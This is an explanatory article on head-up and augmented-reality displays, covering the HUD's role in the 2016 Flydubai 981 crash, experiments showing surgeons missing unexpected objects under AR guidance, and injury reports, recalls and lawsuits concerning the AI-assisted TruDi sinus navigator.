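Flydubai flight 981 from Dubai reached Rostov-on-Don in the early hours, in gusty wind and turbulence. According to *B738, Rostov-on-Don Russia, 2016*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the captain flew by the head-up display (HUD) while the first officer monitored him on conventional screens. The Moscow-based Interstate Aviation Committee led the investigation, which finished on 25 November 2019, according to the committee's official page on the accident, *Boeing 737-800 А6-FDN 19.03.2016* (2016).

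On the first approach, at about 1,100 feet, an automatic warning announced windshear ahead, a sudden change in the wind over a short distance. The captain began to climb away about one second later. The investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Flydubai B738 at Rostov on Don on Mar 19th 2016* (2019), attributed this reaction to preparation and simulator training. They added that the HUD had most likely also helped, because its windshear warning is so conspicuous.

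Crediting the HUD is a reasonable guess, but the crew also heard the warning, and a well-trained captain might have reacted in a second without a HUD. Zheng and colleagues found no significant benefit from a HUD for this kind of warning, although the captains in their study were tired, which could have hidden a small benefit.

The crew then held for nearly two hours, waiting for the weather to improve. In that time, another airliner tried to land three times and then diverted. When the captain tried again, he switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust and flew by hand with the HUD. At about 1,000 feet, a gust and an increase in thrust pushed the speed from 153 to 176 knots in three seconds. The first officer told him to check the speed, and the captain immediately decided to go around.

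The Boeing 737 crew mixed two procedures for climbing away. In a windshear escape manoeuvre, the pilot applies maximum thrust and leaves the wheels and flaps where they are. In a normal go-around, the crew retracts the wheels and some of the flaps and can use less thrust. The captain applied maximum thrust, so he probably intended the escape manoeuvre. But he had said only "go around", and the first officer suggested retracting the flaps to 15 degrees, as in the normal procedure, and the captain agreed. The aircraft, light after hours of burning fuel, now had full thrust and little drag.

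The thrust pushed the nose up so hard that the captain had to push the control column forward with a force of up to 23 kg, and he kept pushing for more than 40 seconds. He should have held the nose 15 degrees up but averaged about 10, and the first officer repeatedly told him to hold 15 degrees. Meanwhile, neither pilot noticed that the speed had reached the limit for the flaps. The investigators described this as a "tunnel effect", in which the pilots were watching only one or two readings. It also affected the first officer, who was not using a HUD, so a demanding task can narrow attention in this way with or without an overlay.

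Trim on a 737 moves the whole horizontal tail, and pilots use it in short bursts so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The captain then held the trim switch for 12 seconds and did not let the column return to neutral. The nose dropped at about 6 degrees a second, and the occupants were briefly weightless and then pressed upwards against their belts. The aircraft hit the runway at about 340 knots, one minute after the go-around began.

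### What the HUD showed, and when

The investigators reconstructed the HUD picture for the moment when the captain began to trim. The target line was above the aircraft symbol, so the HUD was guiding him to raise the nose. Both the HUD and the first officer were right. The investigators think the captain was only trying to relieve the force on his arm and did not mean to point the aircraft down.

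He had made a milder version of the same mistake two hours earlier. During the first go-around, the HUD did direct him to lower the nose, and he held the trim switch for about four seconds while still pushing on the column. Airline staff told the investigators that he might not have known enough about how trim forces work on the 737. The decisive mistake therefore seems to have come from a gap in handling skill that predated the flight. The HUD may have contributed in some way, but he did not follow wrong guidance, so this was not the kind of commission error that an inaccurate overlay can cause.

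The HUD may have played a role a few seconds later, when the aircraft was diving and needed to be recovered. A pilot can see the whole HUD picture only when their head is in the right position, and severe turbulence or negative g (the force that lifts people out of their seats) can move part of the picture out of view. The manufacturer told the investigators that nobody had flight-tested the unit on a 737 across the full range of forces, down to minus 1 g, because the certification rules did not require it. The accident flight reached minus 1.07 g.

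When the nose is more than 20 degrees down, the HUD removes most symbols to make the aircraft's attitude easier to read. Roger Cox, a former senior investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the reconstructed images in Aviation Week's *Accident Investigation Focused On Crew Performance*. At 18 degrees nose-down, the horizon was still visible, and a large inverted V pointed in the direction of recovery. At 20 degrees, the V was gone, and two slanting lines converged towards the top of the display. Some pilots told the investigators that someone under stress might mistake these lines for a runway, because the HUD draws a similar shape for the real runway in its low-visibility landing mode. Cox doubts that the captain had ever seen these images in the simulator.

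For a few seconds, the captain, who had been intent on landing, may have had something like a runway in front of him while recovery was still possible. The nose was about 10 degrees up when he began to trim, so at 6 degrees a second it would have passed 20 degrees down about five seconds after it began to fall. The investigators calculated that pulling the column fully back early in the dive, and holding it there, could still have saved the aircraft.

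But there is no evidence that he read the lines that way, or that he was reading the display at all. By then he was pressing the rudder pedals for no reason connected with the flight, which the investigators took as a sign of complete spatial disorientation. He had also stopped responding to the first officer, who was urging him to pull back.

Another candidate for the disorientation is the somatogravic illusion, in which forward acceleration feels like the nose rising, because the inner ear cannot tell acceleration from tilt. The investigators estimated the false angle from the recorded forces:

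apparent tilt = arctan(forward g ÷ vertical g)

An aircraft that accelerates forward at 0.2 g in otherwise normal flight feels as if it is tilted up by about 11 degrees. The angle grows quickly as the vertical force falls towards zero, so the illusion was strongest once the dive had begun. The investigators found four points in the second go-around where it might have affected the captain, but three of them lasted nine seconds or less, and the first officer showed no sign of it. They concluded that the illusion was not crucial to the start of the emergency, though it may have kept the captain's thumb on the switch longer. Cox thinks it likely that the captain simply lost track of what his thumb was doing.

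### The verdict on the HUD

The official cause was an incorrect aircraft configuration and the crew's handling of the aircraft, followed by the captain's loss of situational awareness at night in instrument conditions. The committee listed ten probable contributing factors, and the HUD is not among them. Most concern the captain, who was not mentally ready to go around again, stopped leading the crew, could not hold the required pitch, did not understand manual trim, and finally became incapable of responding. The crew also mixed the two procedures. Boeing's and the airline's manuals did not require the pilot to say which manoeuvre he was starting, and the airline's manual gave no criteria for recognising that a colleague who was still talking and moving the controls was no longer fit to fly. The other factors were the weather and possible tiredness.

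The committee said that it lacked the objective information to reach a conclusion about the HUD. It added that the display's features, in conditions that normal simulator sessions do not include, could have affected the awareness of a captain who was already under great stress. Anyone who cites the crash as a HUD accident is therefore claiming more than the investigators did.

### What investigators can learn about an overlay

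The Air Force board could reach a firmer view of the display it examined largely because the pilot survived. He could describe the misalignment, the glow and the dark ground, and explain what he was trying to do, none of which a flight recorder captures. But he gave his account after the crash, when he already knew that his speed had been the problem and the display offered a partial excuse. His speed and touchdown were recorded, but the explanation for why he didn't check his speed depends on his memory.

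At Rostov-on-Don, by contrast, the investigators had to reconstruct the display from recorded flight data. FlightGlobal reported during the inquiry that the data showed the HUD was working. Its manufacturer, Rockwell Collins, had rebuilt a series of still images from that data, but the investigators called a continuous video a "very difficult task", possible only for a short stretch of the flight. Even a perfect video would have shown only what the HUD displayed, not how much of it the captain could see from his seat or how he interpreted it.

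The two pilots on flight 981 differed in ways that make it hard to compare their displays. The captain, who used the HUD, lost his bearings, while the first officer, who used the panel, kept telling him the right thing to do. But the captain was also holding the column against a large force and dealing with a go-around he had not wanted, and the first officer was doing neither. Their experience also differed. The only confident conclusions about the displays are that the first officer lost track of the speed despite having the panel, and that the captain lost his bearings even though the HUD's guidance was correct.

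Although the question remained open, seven of the committee's 26 recommendations concern the HUD or similar displays. The committee asked the airline to consider HUDs for both pilots. It asked the FAA and Rockwell Collins to consider flight tests across the full range of forces and a picture that is harder to misread under stress. It also asked certification authorities to consider requiring manufacturers to have equipment that can replay a display in real time from recorded flight data, so that investigators of a later crash would not have to reconstruct it from still images.

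## Surgeons who missed what the overlay did not show

A surgeon working in the sinuses is often a few millimetres from an optic nerve or a carotid artery, with thin bone in between. Conventional navigation systems show the instrument's position on a separate monitor, usually on three views of the patient's scan, so the surgeon has to look away from the operation to read it. AR navigation draws the hidden structures over the surgeon's view instead.

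### From the scan to the outline

Before the operation, the patient has a CT or MRI scan. Someone traces the important structures on the scan, by hand or with software, and the computer joins the tracings into a three-dimensional model. In the operating room, the surgeon can match the model to the patient by touching several markers or landmarks on the head with a tracked pointer. The computer then finds the rotation R and shift t that bring the positions of these points in the scan (x₁ to x_N) as close as possible to the positions the surgeon touched (y₁ to y_N). After that, an infrared camera tracks the patient, the instruments and the endoscope, so the software can draw each contour in the right part of the picture and redraw it as the endoscope moves.

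Many systems then display a figure for how well the markers fit, called the fiducial registration error (a fiducial is a marker used for matching):

FRE = √( (1/N) × Σ |R·xᵢ + t − yᵢ|² )

The surgeon needs to know the error at the artery itself, called the target registration error. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (2009) shows that a small error at the markers does not imply a small error at the artery. The matching absorbs part of the markers' error by moving the whole model, and the displayed figure measures only what is left over. Suppose that every marker has slid 4 mm to the left with the skin since the scan. The computer moves the model 4 mm to the left, the markers fit perfectly and the display reads zero, while the outline of the artery is 4 mm off. A surgeon who takes the low figure as a measure of accuracy will trust the outline more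 than they should.

An overlay matches the patient best where the anatomy is rigid. The bony walls of the sinuses stay where they were in the scan, so an overlay there can stay accurate throughout the operation. But the brain sags and shifts as fluid drains from the opened skull and the tumour comes out. *The Neurosurgeon's Armamentarium for Gliomas*, a review of tools for removing a common type of brain tumour, warns that this shift can make navigation inaccurate, because most systems match the patient to the earlier scan only once, at the start. The review found only one randomised trial of conventional navigation. It showed no difference in the amount of tumour left behind, and patients in the navigated group had a shorter median survival. One trial can't show that navigation shortened their lives, but it doesn't support the idea that navigation helped. Several studies did find better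 results when surgeons combined navigation with MRI scans during the operation, which show where the brain has moved.

The liver is harder still, because it also moves with each breath and when surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas for keyhole surgery. Zohaib, Ozgur and colleagues (2026) explain that existing methods use landmarks on the liver's surface to match the model to the live picture, then use that match to place the tumour inside. The model is three-dimensional and colourless while the picture is flat and coloured, so the computer has little to match. Any error in matching the surface can therefore misplace the tumour, which is hidden from view.

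### The screw and the optic nerve

Pilots in a simulator had missed a jet behind accurate symbols, and surgeons in Toronto wondered whether accurate anatomical contours would have a similar effect in the operating room. *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target point in a cadaver specimen. Seventeen, chosen at random, saw the ordinary endoscope picture. The other 15 saw the same picture with contours of the nearby anatomy drawn on it, including the carotid arteries and the optic nerves.

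The researchers had placed two things in clear view near the target without mentioning them. One was a screw that did not belong there, and the other was an optic nerve that hung down into the sinus, where an instrument could damage it. Afterwards the researchers asked each participant four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw.

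The overlay made the surgeons more accurate. The median distance from the target was 2.10 mm with the contours and 4.13 mm without them. But the surgeons who used it noticed far less:

| Finding | Noticed with the AR view | Noticed with the plain view | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve in the sinus | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 | 0.008 |
| Screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 | 0.041 |
| At least one of the two | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 | < 0.001 |

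The samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. One of the 15 surgeons using the overlay noticed at least one finding, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 32%. Among the 17 with the plain view, 12 did, which is compatible with a rate as low as 44%. The plain view did not protect people very well either, since five of the 17 missed both findings. Only four of all 32 participants mentioned anything unusual in answer to the first, open question.

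The way the researchers measured noticing leaves some room for doubt. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* added trials in which nothing unexpected appeared and found that people in such experiments are biased towards saying they noticed nothing. Some surgeons who seemed to have missed the screw may therefore have seen something but been too unsure to mention it. A direct question about a screw could also suggest to participants that there had been one, leading them to report a screw they hadn't seen. Every specimen contained the screw, so there is no way to tell how often this would happen. But both groups answered the same questions, and neither bias would easily produce a gap of 12 to one.

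A harder problem is that the surgeons with the plain view had no navigation at all, so they lacked both the contours drawn on the picture and the information those contours gave. Perhaps they came across the screw because they had to find their own way and so looked around more.

To address this, the Toronto surgeons ran a second experiment, published in 2014, in which both groups had the same navigation information. Of the 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees who took part, half saw it drawn on the endoscope picture and half saw it on a second monitor. Eight of the 25 who used the overlay noticed the screw, against 15 of the 25 who used the second monitor. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09 for this difference, which was smaller than in the first experiment. The nerve stood out less than it had the first time, and only one participant, in the overlay group, noticed it. The overlay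 no longer made the surgeons more accurate, presumably because both groups now had the same guidance.

Much of the original effect may therefore have come from having guidance, and a smaller part from drawing it on the picture. The second experiment gives only weak evidence that the drawing contributed.

### The swab at the edge of the video

In 2015 the same journal, *Surgical Endoscopy*, published an experiment from Imperial College London that found no effect of AR. Seventy-three surgeons and surgical trainees, with an average of eight years' postgraduate experience, watched a video of a robotic operation to remove part of a kidney. One group saw the plain video, one saw it with a wireframe overlay, and one with a solid overlay. About half of the participants also had to count the movements of two instruments. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle.

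Only three of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched (p < 0.001). The suture was easy to see either way, and about nine in ten people noticed it. The overlay made little difference to how many people noticed the swab. Seven of 24 noticed it with the plain video, seven of 24 with the wireframe and five of 25 with the solid overlay.

The participants in the two studies did very different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Toronto one. In Toronto, the surgeons held the endoscope and the contours helped them reach the target, so they had good reason to watch the contours. In the video experiment, someone else had already done the operation, and participants either counted instrument movements or had no task. The overlay was of no use to them, so they could ignore it completely. The experiment therefore tests whether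 coloured graphics on the picture hide or distract from other things, and it provides little evidence about surgeons who depend on the graphics to do their job.

The video experiment also had little power to detect an effect of the overlay. The difference between the plain video and the solid overlay was nine percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 15. If the solid overlay had really cut the share who noticed the swab from 29% to 7% (the share who noticed the screw with AR in Toronto), an experiment of this size would have found a significant difference only about half the time, at best. Nearly everyone saw the suture, so it left little room for a difference. The two results therefore do not conflict. The lack of a significant overlay effect in the video is weak evidence that AR is harmless, but the effect of counting is strong evidence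 that mental load matters.

The Imperial researchers suggested that load could also explain the Toronto result. Surgeons using image guidance had to keep the tracked probe and a reference frame in the infrared camera's line of sight, an extra task that the video's viewers did not have. If that is right, better equipment could remove much of the harm. But load can't fully explain the result, because the surgeons in Toronto missed objects right beside their target, while the easiest finding to see in the video was in the middle, where people were already looking.

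### Solid shapes, wire mesh and separate screens

An overlapping group at Imperial tested whether the way the overlay is drawn makes a difference. Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, asked 50 novice surgeons to find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery at the base of the brain, in a model head. The unexpected object was a surgical clip. Ten people used each kind of guidance:

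| Guidance | Noticed the clip |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Three scan views on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay, always on | 2 of 10 |
| Wire-mesh overlay, always on | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay, shown on demand | 4 of 10 |

Every kind of guidance made the novices faster and shortened the path of their instruments. The path was shorter with an overlay than with the separate screen. The novices also said they judged depth better with the wire mesh and the on-demand overlay than with the solid one. A solid shape tends to look as if it floats in front of the tissue it should lie beneath, while a mesh lets the surface show through.

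Surgeons noticed the clip least often with solid overlays, which has encouraged the view that designers should use mesh. But two of ten noticed it with solid overlays and four of ten with mesh, and the experiment can't distinguish the two on that difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.63). Depth is a stronger reason to prefer mesh, and so is common sense, because a solid shape covers more of the picture and a surgeon can't notice what it covers.

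The difference that does stand out is between the nine of ten people who noticed the clip without guidance and the 14 of 40 who noticed it with any kind of guidance (p = 0.003). The 40 included people whose guidance was on another screen, so nothing covered their view of the clip. This fits the second Toronto experiment and suggests that guidance narrows a surgeon's search whether or not it lies on top of the scene. A surgeon who knows where to go has less reason to look around. However, the participants were novices, and most had probably never used any of these displays, so learning to read the guidance may have taken up attention that an experienced user would have had free.

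Better alignment would not solve this problem. *Perfect Registration Leads to Imperfect Performance* (2019) describes a randomised trial in which people performed a simulated gallbladder removal with a perfectly aligned overlay, with guidance beside the picture, or with no guidance. Perfect alignment is impossible in a patient but possible in a simulator, where the computer creates the anatomy. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review that discusses a similar comparison, reports that a perfectly aligned overlay caused people to miss important events in the real view. It suggests putting the guidance near the surgical view instead of on it. Six of the novices with the separate screen missed the clip, which is a reason not to expect too much from that change.

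### Why the cause of a miss matters

Psychologists who reviewed the medical experiments on inattentional blindness in 2024 found only 14 papers, four of them on AR. They wrote that to show inattentional blindness rather than another failure of attention, an experiment must use an entirely unexpected object, let people do the main task without noticing it, and measure noticing directly. Three of the four AR experiments used two unexpected objects at once, and someone who spots one may start looking for more, as pilots do after a first surprise.

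This problem affects the first Toronto experiment less than it might seem. Twelve surgeons with the plain view noticed something, and they made 14 sightings in total, so ten saw one object and two saw both. If spotting one object had prompted them to search for others, more of them should have found the second, since the two were close together.

The swab in the kidney video is a more doubtful case. Surgeons expect swabs in an operation, so a participant might have seen this one and forgotten it before being asked.

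The first Toronto experiment still supports the conclusion that the AR view caused the extra misses, because the researchers assigned people to the two views at random. How it caused them remains uncertain, and the remedy depends on the cause. Measures of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention between tasks. If surgeons miss things because they divide their attention poorly, hospitals could train them to do it better. But the same reviewers cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which found that these measures barely predict who notices something unexpected. If that is the problem, practice and talent may do little, and a second person with a different job would help more, such as an assistant who watches the view without the overlay and has no target to reach.

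Qualified surgeons and trainees noticed things missing from the overlay about equally often in both Toronto studies, but the groups were so small that the studies could have missed a real advantage for the experts.

### What surgeons gain from the overlay

The benefits that might offset these drawbacks are uncertain. For *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a review published in June 2026, Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues searched for every study since 2018 that had tested AR navigation on patients. They found 61, mostly in jaw and face surgery, neurosurgery, spinal surgery and orthopaedics. AR often reduced radiation during operations and sometimes shortened them. The studies measured accuracy in such different ways that the reviewers warned against reading the findings as a pooled result. They rated most of the evidence as very low-certainty because the samples were small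 and the risk of bias was high. They collected data on accuracy, usability and obstacles to adoption, but not on whether surgeons missed anything the overlay did not show.

*Usability Study of Augmented Reality Visualization Modalities on Localization Accuracy* (Xie, 2026) tested whether the overlay has to lie on the patient at all. Thirty-eight people, 18 of them surgeons and the rest dental and medical students, wore a HoloLens 2 headset and drew hidden anatomy on the surface of a foam head. On one side of the face they worked with a hologram laid over the head, and on the other side with the same hologram floating next to it. The floating hologram had no registration error because it didn't have to line up with the head, and it couldn't cover anything either.

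The result depended on what they drew. For the points where nerves leave the skull, the average error was 14.4 mm with the overlay and 15.8 mm with the hologram beside the head. The difference was statistically significant, but the investigators had decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 mm would not matter to a surgeon. The overlay's advantage was clearer for the spacing between points, where the error was 3.4 mm against 6.0 mm. There was no difference for the path of a nerve through the lower jaw, and the overlay was worse for the salivary glands (37.1 mm against 34.1 mm). People worked faster with the overlay and found the two equally demanding.

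These errors are well above the 2 mm that surgeons often want, but much of each error comes from the method. The targets lay on or under the bone and the participants drew on the skin, so even a perfect drawing would have been some distance from the target. The comparison between the two displays is still fair, and the overlay had a modest advantage on points and none on larger shapes. The foam head had no screw in it, so the trial can't show whether people notice more when the hologram stands to one side.

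A small experiment by some of the Toronto researchers supports the argument that overlays keep a surgeon's eyes on the patient. UHN, the hospital network where they work, reports that five surgeons removed simulated tumours from plastic models while a projector drew the tumour on the surface. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the operation 100% of the time with the projector and 21.5% of the time with conventional navigation. The rate of cutting into healthy tissue fell from 1.2% to zero. With only five surgeons and such a rare error, that fall may be due to chance, but the change in gaze is too large to dismiss.

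But people can look directly at something without noticing it. Researchers hid a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in a set of chest scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Twenty of them missed it, and more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Overlays may still help surgeons notice things they expect. In a navigation experiment at Queen's University in Canada, people knew that small lights would come on at random on a model thigh bone, and they reacted faster to the lights when the guidance was on a wearable display than on a monitor. Pilots with a head-up display (HUD) were likewise better at detecting the traffic they expected.

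All of the evidence on missed findings comes from cadavers, models, simulators and video. Linxweiler, Pillong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a commercial navigation system with patients, reported in *Augmented reality-enhanced navigation in endoscopic sinus surgery*, but a trial that looked for missed findings would have to be far larger. Suppose that something unexpected turns up in one operation in 100, and that an overlay cuts the share of surgeons who notice it from 70% to 40%. To have a good chance of detecting even that large a drop, researchers would need about 40 such findings in each group, or roughly 8,000 operations in total. Hospitals are unlikely to run such a trial, so evidence of harm to patients comes mainly from reports filed after something has gone wrong, including reports of injuries with one commercial sinus navigator.

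## Reported injuries with an AI-assisted sinus surgery navigator

The TruDi Navigation System helps ear, nose and throat surgeons find their way through the sinuses and along the base of the skull. Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, brought it to market in 2018 and added machine learning in 2021. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received sharply more reports of malfunctions and injuries after the 2021 change. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

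TruDi's main display shows the instrument as a marker on the patient's scan, on a monitor that can also show the endoscope picture. This makes it closer to the second-monitor guidance in the Toronto experiment than to contours drawn on the live view.

### Tracking the tip and labelling the anatomy

TruDi locates instruments magnetically, without machine learning. A pad under the patient's head emits a known magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. A second sensor on the forehead lets the software correct for head movement. At the start, the surgeon traces the patient's face with a probe to match the face to the scan.

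Metal, mobile phones and the electrical tools that seal blood vessels can disturb the tracking. According to Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020), the crosshairs turn from green to yellow when the system detects slight metal interference. If accuracy seems poor and removing metal doesn't help, surgeons should stop navigating and continue with the endoscope alone. But a wrongly calibrated instrument doesn't necessarily disturb the magnetic field, so the surgeon may have to notice that error without a warning.

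The manual gives the accuracy of the tip position as "within 2 mm", while the specification in the FDA files is 2 mm RMS (root mean square). This is the same kind of average as the fiducial registration error, so single readings can be off by more than 2 mm. If the errors followed a bell curve, equally spread in all three directions, a system that only just met the specification would be off by more than 2 mm in about 39% of readings and by more than 4 mm in under 1%. In simulated use, TruDi did better than the specification, with an average error of about 1.2 mm.

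In September 2021, Acclarent launched two machine-learning functions, TruSeg and TruPath (Acclarent, 2021). The software identifies particular parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician". Neither function locates the instrument. A surgeon could therefore see the instrument tip in the correct position but a path through the wrong place, or a correct path but the tip shown 5 mm from its true position.

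The path deserves some suspicion because the shortest route around an obstacle touches the obstacle, unless the software adds a safety margin. If the software has drawn the edge of an artery 2 mm too far back, the shortest path may cut 2 mm into the artery.

Mistakes in the labels can also matter when the screen shows no path. *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a powered blade that works with TruDi to alert the surgeon when the blade comes near the brain or the eyes. The alert can fail to sound if the system has the wrong location for the blade or the eye.

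The 2021 change could also do harm less obviously, because new functions arrive in a software update, which can introduce a tracking fault even if the machine learning works perfectly. Deciding whether "the AI" caused an injury therefore means distinguishing between a wrong label, a wrong path and a fault introduced by the update.

### From eight reports to at least a hundred

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in medical devices, which also appeared as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the first three years or so of the TruDi sinus surgery navigator, before AI was added, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Reuters calls all of these reports unconfirmed.

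At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. In another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Integra replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the system or its AI. This fairly describes what such reports can prove, but it understates the allegations, since most of the injury reports allege a specific fault in the position the system displayed.

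Magnetic tracking locates the instrument tip, while the functions added in 2021 label anatomy and draw paths, so the alleged fault also seems at first to lie outside the machine learning. However, someone filling in a report may not distinguish a misplaced marker from a wrongly outlined artery, since in both cases the instrument appears not to have been where the screen showed it.

### The two lawsuits

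Both lawsuits concern balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Both are in Texas, one in county court and one in federal court.

The first operation took place in June 2022. The patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A clot formed and she had a stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Those records are under a protective order, and Reuters couldn't review them.

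In the second operation, in May 2023, the patient's carotid artery allegedly burst, and she had a stroke the same day. Her suit alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning.

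The 80% figure and the 2 mm tolerance probably measure different things. The 80% target more likely describes how well the software labels anatomy, and nobody can judge it without knowing what counted as a correct label. An 80% overlap between the drawn and true outlines of a large sinus might be harmless, but missing one carotid artery in five would be disastrous.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA file on version 2, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, lists Biosense Webster as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Integra says there is no evidence that the AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

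The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device, because something particular to his technique, equipment or patients could have affected both. Acclarent also paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said patient privacy and the litigation prevented him from commenting.

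The suits were still in progress when Reuters reported on them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), which its editors created in June 2026 for the second operation, records no outcome. It relies on the Reuters investigation and an article about that investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

### What a ninefold rise can mean

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. Chance is a poor explanation. If every report described a separate event, the counts would be compatible with a rise of anywhere from about fivefold to nineteenfold. But a report count depends on more than the safety of the device:

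reports per year = operations per year × share with a problem × share of problems reported

If surgeons used TruDi in three times as many operations, and they and the manufacturer reported three times as large a share of the problems, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the device's safety. The risk could equally have risen a great deal. Reuters does not give the number of operations in either period, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without it.

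Use of the navigator almost certainly grew. A new product starts with few customers, and the earlier period included the pandemic months of 2020, when hospitals postponed many elective operations. Recall records are limited evidence of this growth. In March 2019 Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments that had gone to six states, and in November 2021 it recalled 1,543 that had gone to 39 states. Those counts depend on which batches were faulty, so they don't measure sales. The makers' sales of disposable parts could give a better estimate, since each disposable forehead sensor is for one patient only.

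Reporting may have increased too. The November 2021 recall began six weeks after the machine-learning launch, and recall notices describe what hospitals should look for and include a request to report it. People may also be quicker to file a report when a product's maker advertises its AI.

The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, contain redactions, sometimes describe the same incident twice, and cannot by themselves establish blame. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to Catherman (2025), in *Recall Roundup*. Hospitals must report serious injuries and deaths related to devices, but a surgeon who notices that the marker is off, puts the instrument down and finishes safely may never tell anyone. The reports can therefore miss most of the errors that surgeons caught, which researchers studying overreliance would need for comparison.

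A manufacturer's review may confirm only some of the failures alleged in reports. Medtronic, which makes a heart monitor with AI, examined 16 reports that its device had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that it had missed only one, though the company has an interest in that conclusion. Reuters found that at least 115 (about 8%) of 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

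Surgeon error is possible in any of the cases. Surgeons damaged carotid arteries and punctured the skull base in sinus operations before navigation existed, and some would have done so after 2021 regardless of what the monitor showed.

### Tracking faults without machine learning

Acclarent and Integra have recalled TruDi equipment at least five times because the displayed tip might be wrong:

| Recall began | Equipment | Units | Fault |
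|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Wrong tip orientation on the display |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration |
| September 2023 | Systems with one software version, used with a curette (a scraping tool) | 141 | Displayed tip position differed from the true one |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Wrong calibration |
| October 2025 | Adapters | 1,198 | Possible loss of accuracy with some forehead sensors |

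The 2019 recall, in RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), preceded the machine-learning functions by two and a half years. The instruments in the November 2021 recall, in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), also predate those functions if their lot numbers are production dates, as they appear to be. The lot numbers run from March 2019 to July 2021. The 2021 notice lists damage to the carotid artery and the optic nerve among the possible results of this manufacturing fault "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error".

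RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* (2024) describes another miscalibration, in the July 2024 recall, while its *FDA Recall #Z-0420-2026* (2025) attributes the fault to particular combinations of hardware. The September 2023 recall best fits the idea of a harmful update. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change", and the remedy was a newer version of the software. The record does not connect the change with machine learning, but it does show that a TruDi update could make the system display the tip in the wrong place. One lawsuit's argument that the product was safer before the software changed depends on this being possible.

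All five recalls are Class II, the middle of three grades, which covers faults that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that carry only a remote chance of serious harm. Four involve suction instruments or a curette, not the balloons in the lawsuits, so those four don't directly explain the strokes.

Other navigation systems have had the same problem. In 2017, the year before TruDi's first version reached the market, the FDA wrote to health care providers about accuracy errors in "frameless" systems, which track the patient's head instead of fixing it in a rigid frame. The FDA had received reports of deaths and serious injuries. It advised surgeons working near critical structures to repeatedly touch a recognisable landmark with the instrument and compare the instrument's real position with the displayed one. In June 2024 MedTech Dive reported the fourth recall within 12 months of software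 for Medtronic's StealthStation surgical navigation system, this time for an error that could lead surgeons to place devices incorrectly.

Tracking errors can therefore injure patients without any machine learning, and they are the main alternative to the lawsuits' explanation. But they can't account for the ninefold rise by themselves, because they occurred both before and after 2021. To explain it, they would have had to become more frequent or more likely to be reported.

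### Clearance by comparison

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. According to Reuters, most AI-enabled devices reach the market without tests on patients, and their makers compare them with older devices that had no AI.

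TruDi went through this procedure repeatedly. The FDA (2018) cleared the first version, then called the Acclarent ENT Navigation System, in March 2018. It cleared version 2 in January 2020 by comparison with the first version and a competitor's system, and version 3 in July 2023 by comparison with version 2. The average error in simulated use was 0.63 mm for the first version, 1.1 mm for the second and 1.2 mm for the third. The error nearly doubled overall, yet the FDA found each new version equivalent to the one before. All three averages are well below 2 mm, and the competitor's was 1.79 mm, but a series of comparisons can still result in a device that differs noticeably from the first version. The intended use also expanded from sinus procedures to surgery at the base of the skull, where a millimetre matters more.

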